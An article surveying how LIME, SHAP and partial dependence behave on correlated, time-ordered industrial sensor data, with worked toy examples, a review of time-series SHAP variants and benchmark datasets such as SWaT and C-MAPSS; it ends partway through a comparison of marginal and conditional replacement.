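# Limits of LIME, SHAP and partial dependence on industrial sensor data

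## Sensor streams, the models that read them, and the three explanation methods

LIME, SHAP and partial dependence plots are methods for explaining the output of a machine-learning model. Each one feeds the model altered inputs, records the outputs, and summarizes them as a list of numbers or a curve. None of them requires access to the model's inner workings, so they work on both random forests and deep neural networks. SHAP and LIME are the two most widely adopted techniques of this kind (Lukassen, Herrmann et al., *From XAI to Stories*, 2026).

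Engineers use these methods to explain models that monitor machines. One model might use a water plant's sensor readings to raise an alarm, and another might use a jet engine's readings to predict that it has forty flights left. Someone then has to decide whether to close a valve, remove the engine or ignore the message. An attribution, a number for how much one input contributed to one output, is meant to show them where to look. But the methods change inputs as if each could vary independently, while a running machine's readings are correlated, and each depends on earlier ones.

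### What a plant or machine records

Industrial data come from sensors and actuators. Sensors measure levels, flows, pressures and temperatures in the process, and actuators, such as pumps and valves, carry out commands. Most sensor readings are continuous. Many actuators are either on or off, although a valve in a chemical plant may be set anywhere between open and shut. Programmable logic controllers, which are small industrial computers, read the sensors and command the actuators, and a database called the historian stores the data from both.

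The Secure Water Treatment (SWaT) testbed in Singapore is a small working plant of this type. It filters five gallons a minute in six stages, from raw-water intake through chemical dosing, ultrafiltration, dechlorination and reverse osmosis to storage. Goh, Adepu and colleagues ran it continuously for 11 days and logged 51 sensors and actuators once a second, as they describe in *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment* (2017). They ran the plant normally for seven days and attacked it during the last four, typically by intercepting a sensor value on its way to a controller and replacing it with a false one. They also logged when each attack began and which devices it targeted, so anyone who computes an attribution for an alarm can check whether it identifies the right device. Their paper lists 36 attacks, while iTrust's dataset page, *Secure Water Treatment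 (SWaT)*, lists 41.

*ShaTS* (Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó, 2025) sorts the 51 channels into 25 continuous channels, 19 categorical ones and seven that never change and so carry no information. Five of these seven are backup pumps, which stood idle for the whole recording while the primary pumps ran.

C-MAPSS is NASA's simulator of a large turbofan engine, and the name is also used for the data NASA generated with it. NASA's *CMAPSS Jet Engine Simulated Data* (2025) comes in four subsets, FD001 to FD004, with between 100 and 260 training engines in each. Each row is a snapshot taken during one operating cycle, with three operating settings and 21 sensor readings. An engine begins with an unknown amount of ordinary wear, runs normally for a while and then develops a fault. The training series continue until the engine fails. The test series stop some time before failure,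 and the task is to predict how many cycles remain. FD001 and FD003 have one operating condition, at sea level, while FD002 and FD004 have six. FD001 and FD002 contain one kind of fault, degradation of the high-pressure compressor. FD003 and FD004 also include fan degradation.

Saxena, Goebel and colleagues wrote the rule for how the damage grows, in *Damage Propagation Modeling for Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Simulation*, so it is known exactly. The flow and efficiency of a component decline at an exponential rate from a random starting point. The engine fails when a health index, defined as the smallest of several operating margins, reaches zero. The data therefore include the true remaining life of every engine, but no list of the sensors that should matter for predicting it.

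The Tennessee Eastman process is older. *A plant-wide industrial process control problem* (Downs and Vogel, 1993) described a simulated chemical plant in which a reactor, a separator and a recycle loop turn gases into two liquid products, with 12 valves to manipulate and 41 measurements to monitor. The simulation was modelled on a real process, according to *Revision of the Tennessee Eastman Process Model* (Bathelt, Ricker and Jelali), which later repaired the code and added measurements and disturbances. Many studies use a standard recording of the simulator's output instead of running the simulator. According to *Optimising Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control* (2025), the recording holds 52 variables sampled every three minutes and covers 21 faults, which begin after eight hours in the test files.

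In *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (ICS stands for industrial control systems), Fung, Zeng and Bauer used the simulator to create 89 anomalies whose source is certain. They overwrote the value of one sensor or actuator at a time, shifting it by two to five standard deviations, and let the rest of the simulated plant react.

### Why the readings move together

Some channels move together because they measure nearly the same thing. The C-MAPSS sensors listed in *A Novel Preprocessing-Driven Approach to Remaining Useful Life (RUL) Prediction* (Imbert, Adewumi and Han, 2026) include total and static pressure at the outlet of the high-pressure compressor, as well as physical fan speed, corrected fan speed and fan inlet temperature. Corrected speed is physical speed adjusted for inlet temperature, so any two of these three values determine the third, apart from noise. Changing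 one by more than the noise while leaving the other two alone creates a row that no engine could produce.

Physics links other channels more loosely. SWaT has separate flow meters for the water entering the reverse-osmosis membranes, the water passing through them and the water they reject, and these flows have to balance. Tanks add delays between channels. When Goh and colleagues started the plant from empty, the first tank took about five hours to fill and the tanks of the third and fourth stages took about six, since the water had to pass through chemical dosing first. A reading at one end of the plant may therefore correlate best with a reading at the other end an hour later.

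Controllers also act on sensor readings, so a false reading can change the physical process. In one SWaT attack, Goh and colleagues raised the reported level of the ultrafiltration feed tank to 1,100 mm for about seven minutes. The controller responded to the apparent surplus by running the pump that feeds the next stage, and the true level fell below its low mark. After another attack, which lasted 12 minutes, the data took nearly two hours to settle.

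Control can also hide the variable that a fault affects. *The revised Tennessee Eastman process simulator as testbed for SPC and DoE* explains that without control the plant soon leaves its permitted range and shuts down, so the usual control scheme runs it with 19 feedback loops. These loops adjust valves to keep the regulated quantities close to their set-points. *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026) gives the example of a thermal disturbance that the cooling loop absorbs by changing the position of a valve. An engineer who looks for the channel that departed from normal will find the valve, even though it is working correctly.

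Operating regimes complicate the interpretation of sensor data. The Tennessee Eastman plant has six modes, defined by product mix and production rate, and *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) reports that flows, pressures and temperatures have distinct statistical properties in the three modes it studied. Ramasso and Saxena observe in *Review and Analysis of Algorithmic Approaches Developed for Prognostics on CMAPSS Dataset* that the operating conditions in C-MAPSS mask the effects of faults. A pressure that is normal in one regime may indicate a fault in another, and a correlation that holds across the full dataset may disappear or change sign within a single regime.

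Finally, each channel correlates with its own past. A tank's level now is its level a second ago, plus what flowed in and minus what flowed out. The Tennessee Eastman data are also autocorrelated at most sampling rates, so a reading usually adds little information to the one before it.

### The sensor window and the three tasks

Since a single snapshot shows little about a trend, most models receive a sensor window, which is a block of the most recent readings with $w$ time steps and $d$ sensors, counting actuators as sensors. The window slides forward as new data arrive, and the stride is how far it moves each time. Fung and colleagues gave their neural networks 50 steps, which with SWaT's 51 channels makes 2,550 readings per output. Franco de la Peña and colleagues used ten steps. For C-MAPSS, a window of about 30 cycles is common, and Imbert and colleagues count more than 17,000 examples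 when the 100 training engines of FD001 are cut into such windows. These examples are far from independent, because at a stride of one, neighbouring windows share all but one of their time steps.

Models that read sensor windows mostly perform one of three tasks. The first is anomaly detection. An anomaly detector trains on normal operation only, which suits industry because faults and attacks are rare and no list of them is complete. In the version that Fung and colleagues tested, the model predicts the next reading of every channel from the window before it, and the monitoring software compares the prediction $\hat{x}_{t,j}$ with the reading $x_{t,j}$ that arrives:

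$$e_t=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left(x_{t,j}-\hat{x}_{t,j}\right)^2$$

An alarm sounds when $e_t$ exceeds a threshold. Fung and colleagues set the threshold for their neural networks at the 99.95th percentile of the errors on held-out normal data. Other detectors compress the window and reconstruct it, and their error is the difference between the original and the reconstruction.

Predicting remaining useful life (RUL), the time or number of cycles left before a machine fails, is a regression problem in which the model takes a window of sensor readings and outputs one number. Researchers who work on C-MAPSS usually cap the training target at 125 cycles, because a young engine's sensors give little sign of whether 150 or 250 cycles remain. They also tend to report a score that penalizes a late prediction more than an equally early one, because a late prediction can let the engine fail before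 it is serviced.

A fault classifier learns from labelled examples and returns a probability for each fault it was trained on. Its weakness is that, unlike an anomaly detector, it needs examples of every fault in advance. Papers do not always distinguish between the two. *ShaTS* calls its model an anomaly detector, but the model was trained on labelled SWaT attacks and raises an alarm when its output exceeds 0.5, so it is a two-class classifier.

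All three methods explain a single number, $f(x)$, so the model's task affects what they can explain. A RUL model outputs one number, and a classifier outputs one per fault. A detector that predicts 51 channels outputs 51, so the analyst has to choose which one to explain. Fung and colleagues applied LIME and SHAP only to the model's output for the channel with the largest error. That is a reasonable workaround, but it explains one prediction, not the alarm as a whole.

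### Three methods on one small model

A toy model with two inputs is enough to show how the methods work and where they differ. Suppose a monitoring model turns bearing temperature $x_1$ and vibration $x_2$, in arbitrary units, into an alarm score:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=2x_1+x_2+x_1x_2$$

The product term increases each input's effect when the other is high. The current reading is $(2,1)$, which scores 7. Replacement values come from a background set of earlier examples. Here the set has only two, $(0,0)$, which scores 0, and $(1,1)$, which scores 4.

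Two more terms come from game theory. A player is the unit that receives one attribution, in this case temperature or vibration. A coalition is a set of players that keep their observed values while the others take replacement values. Two players can form four coalitions:

| Players kept at observed value | Score with the rest at their average | Weight in LIME | Mean score with the rest drawn from the background set |
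|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature and vibration | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| Temperature | 5.5 | 1/2 | 5.5 |
| Vibration | 2.5 | 1/2 | 2.5 |
| Neither | 1.75 | 1/4 | 2 |

**LIME.** The name stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed to replace the complicated model, in the neighbourhood of one input, with a model simple enough to read. Their procedure generates altered copies $z$ of the input, queries the original model once for each, weights the copies by their closeness to the original, and fits a simple function $g$ to the answers:

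$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g}\ \sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

$z'$ is a string of ones and zeros that marks which players kept their values, $D$ is a distance, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off. The function $g$ is usually linear, and its coefficients are the attributions. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity; Ribeiro and colleagues used it to limit the number of non-zero coefficients.

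For the toy model, let the weight halve with each player replaced, as in the table, and leave out the penalty. Weighted least squares then gives

$$g(z')=1.42+4.25\,z'_1+1.25\,z'_2$$

Temperature receives 4.25 and vibration 1.25. With both present, the fitted line gives 6.92, slightly below the true score of 7, because a straight line cannot represent the product term.

A second form of LIME adds random noise to the readings instead of switching them on and off. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Accurate Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Maged, Haridy and Shen, 2024) describes this form in its review of industrial applications. In the toy model, raising the temperature one unit from its current reading changes the score to 10, and lowering it one unit changes the score to 4. The same changes in vibration give the same scores. A linear fit to these points has a slope of 3 for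 both inputs, so temperature and vibration are now equally important. Both forms are calculated correctly, but the LIME results in two reports may be different quantities. The noise form measures how strongly the score reacts to small changes around the current readings, while the on/off form measures how much the score falls when an input returns to its average.

**SHAP.** The second method divides a total. Lloyd Shapley's value from cooperative game theory gives each player the average of what it adds to the coalitions it could join:

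$$\varphi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

$N$ is the set of all players and $v(S)$ is the value of coalition $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before player $i$ when the players arrive in random order.

SHAP, for SHapley Additive exPlanations, applies this to a model. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, define $v(S)$ as the model's expected output given the observed values of the players in $S$. Taken literally, this calls for conditional replacement, in which the absent players take values that are plausible beside those that stay. To simplify the computation Lundberg and Lee allow an assumption of independence, which leads to marginal replacement: draw the absent values from the background set without regard to the ones that stay.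 With $K$ stored examples that means

$$v(S)\approx\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}f\bigl(x^{S},x_k^{\bar S}\bigr)$$

where $x^S$ holds the observed values of the players in $S$ and $x_k^{\bar S}$ holds the other players' values from stored example $k$. The last column of the table contains these averages. If temperature arrives first, it lifts the score from 2 to 5.5, and vibration then adds 1.5. If vibration arrives first, it adds 0.5 and temperature adds 4.5. Averaging the two orders gives temperature $(3.5+4.5)/2=4$ and vibration $(1.5+0.5)/2=1$. Starting from the background average of 2, the attributions lead exactly to the score: $2+4+1=7$.

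That exactness is one of four axioms that single out the Shapley value:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the value of the full coalition minus that of the empty one.
- Symmetry: two players that add the same amount to every coalition receive the same attribution.
- Dummy player: a player that adds one fixed amount to every coalition receives that amount, and so zero if it never adds anything.
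- Additivity: if a game is the sum of two games, each player's attribution is the sum of its attributions in the two.

The toy model offers a check on the last of these. For the linear part, $2x_1+x_2$, each attribution is the coefficient times the distance from the background mean, which gives 3 for temperature and 0.5 for vibration. The product term alone gives 1 and 0.5, so the totals are 4 for temperature and 1 for vibration, as before.

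Lundberg and Lee restate the case with their own properties. Local accuracy is the same as efficiency. Missingness means that an absent input gets zero attribution. Consistency means that if a model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before in every coalition, its attribution must not fall. They prove that only one additive explanation has all three properties. The theorem is often cited as a reason to trust SHAP, and it is a good reason to trust how SHAP divides $v$ among the inputs. But it assumes $v$ has already been chosen, and on correlated sensor data much of the trouble comes from that choice.

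LIME and SHAP are closely related, though their formulas look different. Lundberg and Lee found the weights that make LIME's regression return Shapley values, and the resulting algorithm, Kernel SHAP, works with any model. It puts infinite weight on the empty and full coalitions, which forces the fitted linear model to match the original model's output for both. In the toy model, those outputs are 2 and 7, so the two players' values must sum to 5. The two one-player coalitions have equal weight, and the best fit to them again gives values of 4 and 1.

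**Partial dependence.** The third method produces a curve. To find the partial dependence of the model on input $j$ at some value $a$, set input $j$ to $a$ in every one of $n$ stored examples, leave the other inputs as they are, and average the outputs:

$$PD_j(a)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}f\bigl(a,\,x^{(k)}_{-j}\bigr)$$

In the toy model, a temperature of $a$ gives a score of $2a$ when paired with the stored vibration of 0 and $3a+1$ when paired with the stored vibration of 1. The average is $2.5a+0.5$, so the partial dependence curve passes through 0.5, 3 and 5.5 at temperatures of 0, 1 and 2. The figure 5.5 also appears in the table as SHAP's value for temperature alone, because both calculations pair a temperature of 2 with every stored vibration. The model's slope for temperature is 2 when vibration is 0 and 3 when it is 1, but the averaged curve shows only a slope of 2.5. Accumulated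 local effects, an alternative curve, add up small changes in the score among examples that already lie near each value.

LIME shows which inputs drive the output near a particular window. SHAP shows how much each input contributes to the difference between the output and the background average. Partial dependence shows how the model's average output changes as one sensor's reading moves through its range, so it does not explain any particular alarm. All three methods query the model at altered inputs. For example, the toy background set contains a cool, still bearing and a warm, vibrating one, but the SHAP calculation needed the model's score for a cool, vibrating bearing.

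Sensor data strain three assumptions in these calculations. The first is that one input can change while the others stay fixed, which redundant instruments, conservation laws and control loops all contradict. The second is that order does not matter. The formulas treat the players as an unordered set, so readings from the start and end of the window enter in the same way. The third is that model queries take little compute. An exact Shapley calculation needs the value of every coalition, which means four values for the toy model and about 2.25 quadrillion for SWaT's 51 channels, even if each channel counts as a single player for the whole window.

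## Choosing what to explain: single readings, time steps, sensors or groups

SHAP and the on/off form of LIME both assign attributions to a list of players, the parts of the input being explained, and an engineer can choose what those players are. In a window of sensor data, a player can be a single reading, all readings at one time step, one sensor's readings across the whole window, or a block of readings from several sensors over part of the window. This choice changes the attributions, so the engineer has to make it before running either method.

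### Every reading as its own player

The simplest choice is to flatten the window by laying the time steps end to end in one row of $w \times d$ inputs, and to treat each input as a player. The row soon gets long. The SWaT model of Franco de la Peña and colleagues encoded each valve or pump as several yes/no columns, one for each state. This brought the total to 69 columns per step, or 690 inputs for a ten-step window.

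Treating every reading as a separate player splits the credit into small shares. Suppose a detector responds to the average level of a tank over 50 steps, and a high level adds 0.5 to the alarm score. Each of the 50 readings receives 0.01. A single flow reading that adds 0.03 then ranks first, although the tank level contributes far more in total. *WindowSHAP* (Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues, 2022) describes this effect for hospital data: when many readings depend on one another, their joint contribution is divided into many small Shapley values.

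Flattening also discards the order of the readings, which the model may depend on. For example, a model might output the latest reading minus the previous one, with a background average of 3 for both. If the sensor holds steady at 5, the output is zero, but the attributions are +2 for the latest reading and −2 for the previous one. If the sensor climbs from 5 to 7, they are +4 and −2. The rise of 2 that the model responded to appears only in their sum.

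### Summing afterwards or grouping beforehand

The usual solution is to compute an attribution for every reading, then add up those that belong to the same sensor. Franco de la Peña and colleagues found this practice in most of the industrial frameworks they reviewed that trace a result to particular sensors, including one that predicts the remaining life of turbofan engines. It works if each sensor affects the output separately, but if sensors interact, the sum can differ from the attribution a sensor would receive if its readings were treated together as a single player.

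Suppose the output is 1 when two readings of sensor A and one reading of sensor B all keep their observed values, and 0 otherwise. If each reading is a separate player and the players are added in random order, the output changes from 0 to 1 when the last one is added. Each reading is last a third of the time, so each receives 1/3, and sensor A's total is 2/3. If the sensors are the players instead, A's two readings are added at the same time. Each sensor is last in one of the two possible orders, so A and B receive 1/2 each.

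The same reasoning covers any model. Every value function can be written as a sum of all-or-nothing terms, each of which adds an amount $d_T$ only when all the readings in some set $T$ are present. The Shapley value splits $d_T$ equally among the players involved. For a sensor $G$, the two procedures therefore give

$$\text{summed: }\sum_{T} d_T\,\frac{|T\cap G|}{|T|}\qquad\qquad \text{grouped: }\sum_{T:\,T\cap G\neq\varnothing}\frac{d_T}{n_T}$$

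where $n_T$ is the number of sensors with at least one reading in $T$. A term that involves only one sensor goes to that sensor in full either way. The gap comes from interactions between sensors that bring different numbers of readings to them.

Summing therefore gives a sensor a larger attribution when it has more inputs. If the output in the example depended on ten readings of A, A's total would rise to 10/11, while its share as a single player would stay at 1/2. Logging one instrument more often could raise its attribution without any change in the machine. Both calculations are correct, but the grouped answer is more useful for deciding which of two instruments to inspect, because replacing either instrument's readings brings the output to zero. In tests by Franco de la Peña and colleagues, grouping beforehand also identified the attacked device in SWaT more often than summing did.

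Economists have the same problem with forecasting models that take a year of monthly values for each variable. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (García-García, Hidalgo and Sandubete, 2025) describes a remedy, Vector SHAP, which treats all past values of one variable as a single player.

### Players along the time axis

TimeSHAP, one of the earlier adaptations of SHAP to sequences, can explain a prediction by time step or by feature, which here corresponds to a sensor. Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2020) built it for a model that detects stolen bank accounts. To explain time steps, the method replaces everything recorded at a step with training averages, and to explain features, it replaces one feature at every step.

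Using time steps as the players shows when the decisive event happened. In the bank data, the latest event accounted for only 41% of the score on average. In one flagged account it contributed almost nothing, because a change of account settings four events earlier had already revealed the fraud. An explanation limited to the current input would have missed that change. In a plant, the equivalent is a disturbance that enters the window well before the alarm.

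Long histories have too many time steps to treat each one as a separate player, so TimeSHAP merges the older steps. It moves a dividing line back from the latest event. At each position, it treats the older events as one player and the newer events as another, and computes both attributions from the four possible coalitions. Once the older events' attribution falls below a tolerance, TimeSHAP keeps them merged. With the tolerance Bento and colleagues chose, the median history shrank from about 139 events to 14 players.

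Nayebi and colleagues object that this rule assumes old events matter least. If one early step does matter, the line has to move back past it, and every unimportant step after it remains a separate player. The rule's use of a total is a second weakness. If some old readings push the score up and others push it down by the same amount, their combined attribution is near zero, and the method merges them even though each one matters.

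TimeSHAP can also explain single cells, meaning one feature at one time step. It first finds the most important steps and features, then treats each cell where they cross as a separate player and groups the remaining cells into larger players. In an example from Bento and colleagues with 60 steps and 10 features, choosing two important steps and three important features reduces the 600 cells to 13 players.

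WindowSHAP makes a different cut: each player is one variable over one stretch of time. Its authors call these stretches windows, but "segment" avoids confusion with the sensor window as a whole. The method comes in three versions:

- The stationary version uses segments of equal length. In one hospital data set with 62 variables over 120 hours, 20-hour segments reduced 7,440 players to 372.
- The sliding version moves one segment along the series. At each position, every variable has two players, one inside the segment and one outside, and a time step's attribution is the average over the segments that contain it.
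- The dynamic version starts with each variable as a single player and halves any segment whose attribution exceeds a threshold, until none does or the number of segments reaches a limit.

The dynamic version can keep fine detail anywhere in the window, including at the start, but its threshold is hard to set. The attributions add up to the difference between the output and its baseline, so a threshold that suits one prediction may be too high or too low for the next, as Nayebi and colleagues acknowledge. They also note that the stationary version uses one segment length for all variables, even if some change much faster than others. In a machine, vibration can change within a second while oil temperature takes an hour.

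Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2025), in *TSHAP*, reduce the game to two players: a sliding segment $s$ and everything outside it. The segment's Shapley value then needs only four model outputs:

$$\varphi(s)=\tfrac12\bigl[f(x)-f(x\text{ without }s)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[f(\text{only }s)-f(\text{background})\bigr]$$

This is exact for each segment, but each position of the segment is a new game, so the results need not add up across the series. If an output of 1 requires all three of a set of widely separated readings, each reading receives 1/2 in its own game, for a total of 1.5.

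Overlapping segments also spread credit to neighbouring steps. Le Nguyen and Ifrim tested this on artificial series of 200 steps containing two bursts of a sine wave. They used a hand-written model that counts cycles, so they knew which steps should receive credit. TSHAP found 98% of the relevant steps, but only 49% of the steps it marked were relevant. A second version merges neighbouring segments that have substantial attributions and evaluates the merged region as one player. With this version, 95% of the marked steps were relevant, but it found only 78% of the relevant steps. TSHAP handles only one series at a time, so it cannot compare sensors.

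SequenceSHAP explains longer subsequences. According to *Feature Attribution-Based Explainability Analysis of Deep Learning Models in Predictive Process Monitoring* (Sahatova, Oyamada and colleagues, 2026), it borrows the idea of a session from recommendation systems, where a session groups events that occur close together in time. It cuts all variables at the same points in time, which suits a plant-wide change of operating mode better than a fault that begins in one pump and reaches the next tank an hour later.

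### Segments in LIME, and where to cut

LIME can use the same players, since its ones and zeros can stand for segments as well as single readings. LIMESegment and TS-MULE both work this way and differ from simpler versions in how they choose where to cut the series. LIMESegment assumes that every part of a series is either a repeating pattern or an anomaly. It splits the series into short pieces, finds each piece's closest match elsewhere in the series, and cuts where neighbouring pieces have different matches. TS-MULE extends segment-based LIME to several variables. Sahatova and colleagues list two of the techniques it uses to find segments: the matrix profile, which records how far each piece is from its closest match, and SAX, which converts a series into a string of letters.

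Dividing a time series into carefully chosen segments has improved explanations less than one might expect. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025) compared eight ways of dividing a series, including LIMESegment's, with four classifiers on five data sets. The number of segments affected the quality of the explanations more than the method of division did, and equal-length segments usually did at least as well as the elaborate alternatives. Exceptions included one neural network that classified stars by their brightness over time. LIMESegment also did worse on Le Nguyen and Ifrim's artificial series, where its attributions had a cosine similarity of 0.27 to the correct ones (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.62 for LEFTIST, an older LIME variant that uses equal segments.

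None of these data sets comes from a monitored machine, but equal segments are a sensible default until someone shows that better-chosen segment boundaries help on machine data.

If segments differ in length, a plot that gives every time step its segment's full attribution counts that attribution once per step, so a ten-step segment with an attribution of 0.5 shows a total of 5. Papadeas and colleagues recommend dividing the attribution by the segment's length, as WindowSHAP already did, and found that this improved the scores in the vast majority of cases.

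### Players that join several sensors

ShaTS, the method of Franco de la Peña and colleagues, fixes its groups before computing anything. A group can be all readings at one time step, one input over the whole window, or a set of inputs that belong together. For SWaT, they used the third kind in two ways. They first grouped all the columns of each device, which gave 44 players and reunited the yes/no columns of each valve. They then grouped the devices by treatment stage, which gave six players. These groups require only a list of what is connected to what, without any statistics, and an operator will recognise them. But the list reflects how engineers divided the plant, and the model may have learned to combine sensors from different stages.

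*GroupSegment-SHAP* (Kim and Park, 2026) instead learns its groups from data, in two steps. It first clusters the variables by how strongly each pair is related in the training data, using a statistic that also picks up non-linear relationships. Then, for each window to be explained, it cuts each group's readings where their distribution changes, so the cuts can differ from group to group. A player is one group of variables between two cuts. In a heart recording with 12 channels and 1,000 time steps, this reduced 12,000 readings to about 32 players on average.

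Kim and Park compared GroupSegment-SHAP with Kernel SHAP, TimeSHAP, SequenceSHAP, WindowSHAP and TSHAP in four domains: human movement recorded by a phone, the operation of an electrical transformer, heart recordings and the S&P 500 index. In all four, masking the readings that GroupSegment-SHAP ranked highest worsened the predictions most. Such deletion tests cannot show that an attribution is correct, so Kim and Park also generated artificial data in which they knew which readings determined the output.

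These artificial windows had 12 variables in four groups and 100 time steps in five segments. One or two blocks of variables and time determined the output, and in one setting irrelevant blocks correlated with the relevant one. The score was the number of readings that were both highlighted by a method and relevant, divided by the number that were either. GroupSegment-SHAP averaged 0.403, 24.4% higher than the strongest competitor, SequenceSHAP, which averaged 0.324. The other four methods scored between 0.08 and 0.09.

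The result deserves some caution because Kim and Park built the true patterns as blocks of grouped variables over a segment, the shape their method looks for. They acknowledge that this may favour it. Even with this possible advantage, an overlap of 0.4 means that much of the pattern is missing or surrounded by irrelevant readings. When they scored whole players instead of single readings, the method's lead over SequenceSHAP shrank to 7%.

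Their domains are also fairly different from machine monitoring. The transformer data come closest, but they have only seven variables, and the task is to forecast the load an hour ahead rather than explain an alarm or predict a failure. The data include no control loops that hide a fault in a valve position, and no recorded attacks. Kim and Park left out ShaTS because it needs expert-defined groups, so the comparison does not show whether learned groups work better than groups based on a plant's own wiring and piping diagrams.

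In their further tests, random groups of variables scored worse than no groups in all four domains. On the transformer data, the full method scored 25.9 in the deletion test. Replacing its cuts with equal segments lowered this to 23.3, and keeping its way of cutting but treating every variable separately lowered it to 18.2. The choice of sensor groups therefore mattered more than the exact position of the cuts, which fits the findings of Papadeas and colleagues.

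A grouping learned from all the training data also ignores differences between operating regimes. Kim and Park simulated a change in the dependencies between variables and recomputed the groups for each segment. The overlap score rose only from 0.531 to 0.545, well within the spread of the results. Regimes in real plants may differ more sharply than in this simulation, but this result gives no reason to try regrouping first.

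### Inputs computed from the signal

Many monitoring models receive values computed from the raw readings instead of the readings themselves. For a vibration sensor, these are often statistics over a stretch of signal, such as the root mean square (RMS), which measures overall vibration strength, and kurtosis, which rises when the signal has sharp spikes. Franco de la Peña and colleagues describe a detector for rotating machinery that computes such statistics from every sensor over 100 seconds, and a fault classifier that uses RMS, skewness and shape factor. In both cases, the explanation gave each statistic its own SHAP value and did not combine the values by sensor.

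Explaining summary statistics separately raises the same problem as flattening. Suppose an alarm depends jointly on three statistics from an accelerometer and one from a thermometer. Summing the separate attributions gives the accelerometer 3/4 and the thermometer 1/4, while treating the two sensors as players gives them half each. The statistics also depend on each other. Shape factor is RMS divided by the mean absolute value, so changing RMS while keeping the other two gives a combination of values that no signal can have.

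An analyst can also group features by statistic instead of by sensor, treating the kurtosis values from all accelerometers as one player and their RMS values as another. The attributions then indicate what kind of change drove the alarm, such as sharp impacts or generally stronger vibration, which can help to tell one fault from another. No grouping of these statistics can recover the timing within the 100 seconds, because each value summarises the whole period. For models that take the raw series, *timeXplain* (Mujkanovic, Doskoč and colleagues, 2020) defines players as stretches of time, parts of the frequency spectrum or statistics of the series. For rotating machines, where many faults have characteristic frequencies, a frequency band may be more informative than any stretch of time.

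### Matching the unit to the decision

The best unit depends on what someone will do with the answer. The table uses the ten-step SWaT window with 44 active devices.

| Player | Number of players | What the attribution can show | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| One device at one time step | 440 | The device and the exact moment | Trends, and effects spread thinly over many steps |
| One time step | 10 | When the decisive change occurred | Which device changed |
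| One device | 44 | Which instrument or actuator to inspect | When it mattered |
| One device over half the window | 88 | Roughly when each device mattered | Changes that run across the cut |
| One treatment stage | 6 | Which part of the plant to inspect | Which device in the stage is responsible |

For most alarms, it is good to start by explaining devices, because technicians inspect and replace devices. Time steps suit an investigator reconstructing how an incident began. Stages are useful when the evidence about single devices is ambiguous. In one SWaT attack on a valve, ShaTS assigned most of the importance to another valve nearby, but it still identified the right stage when it scored stages instead of devices.

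When a single player covers many readings, its attribution shows only their net effect. Nayebi and colleagues describe a patient whose heart rate pointed towards survival in the first half of the record and towards death in the second. Dynamic WindowSHAP gave the two halves opposite attributions. With a single player for heart rate, these would have partly cancelled, or cancelled completely if they had been equally strong. In the same way, an explanation of a remaining-life prediction could miss a compressor pressure that looks healthy early in the window and alarming at the end.

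Grouping correlated sensors can hide which one is faulty. Two pressure gauges on the same pipe belong in one group because their readings normally move together and the model may use either one. But if one gauge drifts, the attribution is for the pair, and the technician still has to find the bad gauge.

An engineer can look inside the group with the largest attribution by running the explanation again with only that group split. If that group is SWaT's ultrafiltration stage, its eight devices and the five other stages make 13 players instead of 44. But the attributions from the two runs are not directly comparable. In the earlier example, splitting sensor A into its two readings cuts sensor B's share from 1/2 to 1/3, although neither B nor the model has changed.

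## Filling in absent sensors when readings are correlated

A model that takes 51 channels cannot run on 30, so SHAP has to fill in the absent sensors, and the attributions depend on how it does so. Marginal and conditional replacement correspond to two different value functions:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]\qquad\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\,\big|\,X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

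Here $x_S$ stands for the observed readings of the coalition and $X_{\bar S}$ for the random readings of the absent sensors. Only the conditional average takes the observed readings into account when filling in the absent ones. Suppose a pump is running and the flow meter downstream of it is absent. Marginal replacement also uses flows from times when the pump was off, so the model sometimes receives readings that show a running pump with no flow. Conditional replacement uses only flows that occur with the pump on.

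Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, say the value function is often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution. Value functions based on marginal and conditional replacement agree when the inputs are independent, but generally give different attributions when the inputs are correlated. Many papers call marginal replacement "interventional" and conditional replacement "observational".

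Marginal replacement preserves correlations among the absent sensors, because SHAP normally takes all their values from the same stored example. It breaks the correlations between the absent sensors and those that keep their observed readings.

### Two thermometers that always agree

Suppose two thermometers in the same oil bath always agree, and their readings are scaled to average zero. One model computes $f=x_1$ and another computes $f=10x_1-9x_2$. Since $x_1=x_2$ in every recorded row, the models make the same predictions there, and testing on recorded data can't distinguish them. If both thermometers now read 2, both models output 2.

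Marginal SHAP again gives each input its coefficient times its distance from the mean, $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, a formula for linear models that Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, use to compare the two replacements. The attributions are $(2,0)$ for $f=x_1$ and $(10\times2,\,-9\times2)=(20,-18)$ for $f=10x_1-9x_2$. The coalition values show where these numbers come from:

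| Kept at its reading of 2 | $f=x_1$, marginal | $f=10x_1-9x_2$, marginal | Either model, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither thermometer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Thermometer 1 | 2 | 20 | 2 |
| Thermometer 2 | 0 | −18 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 2 |
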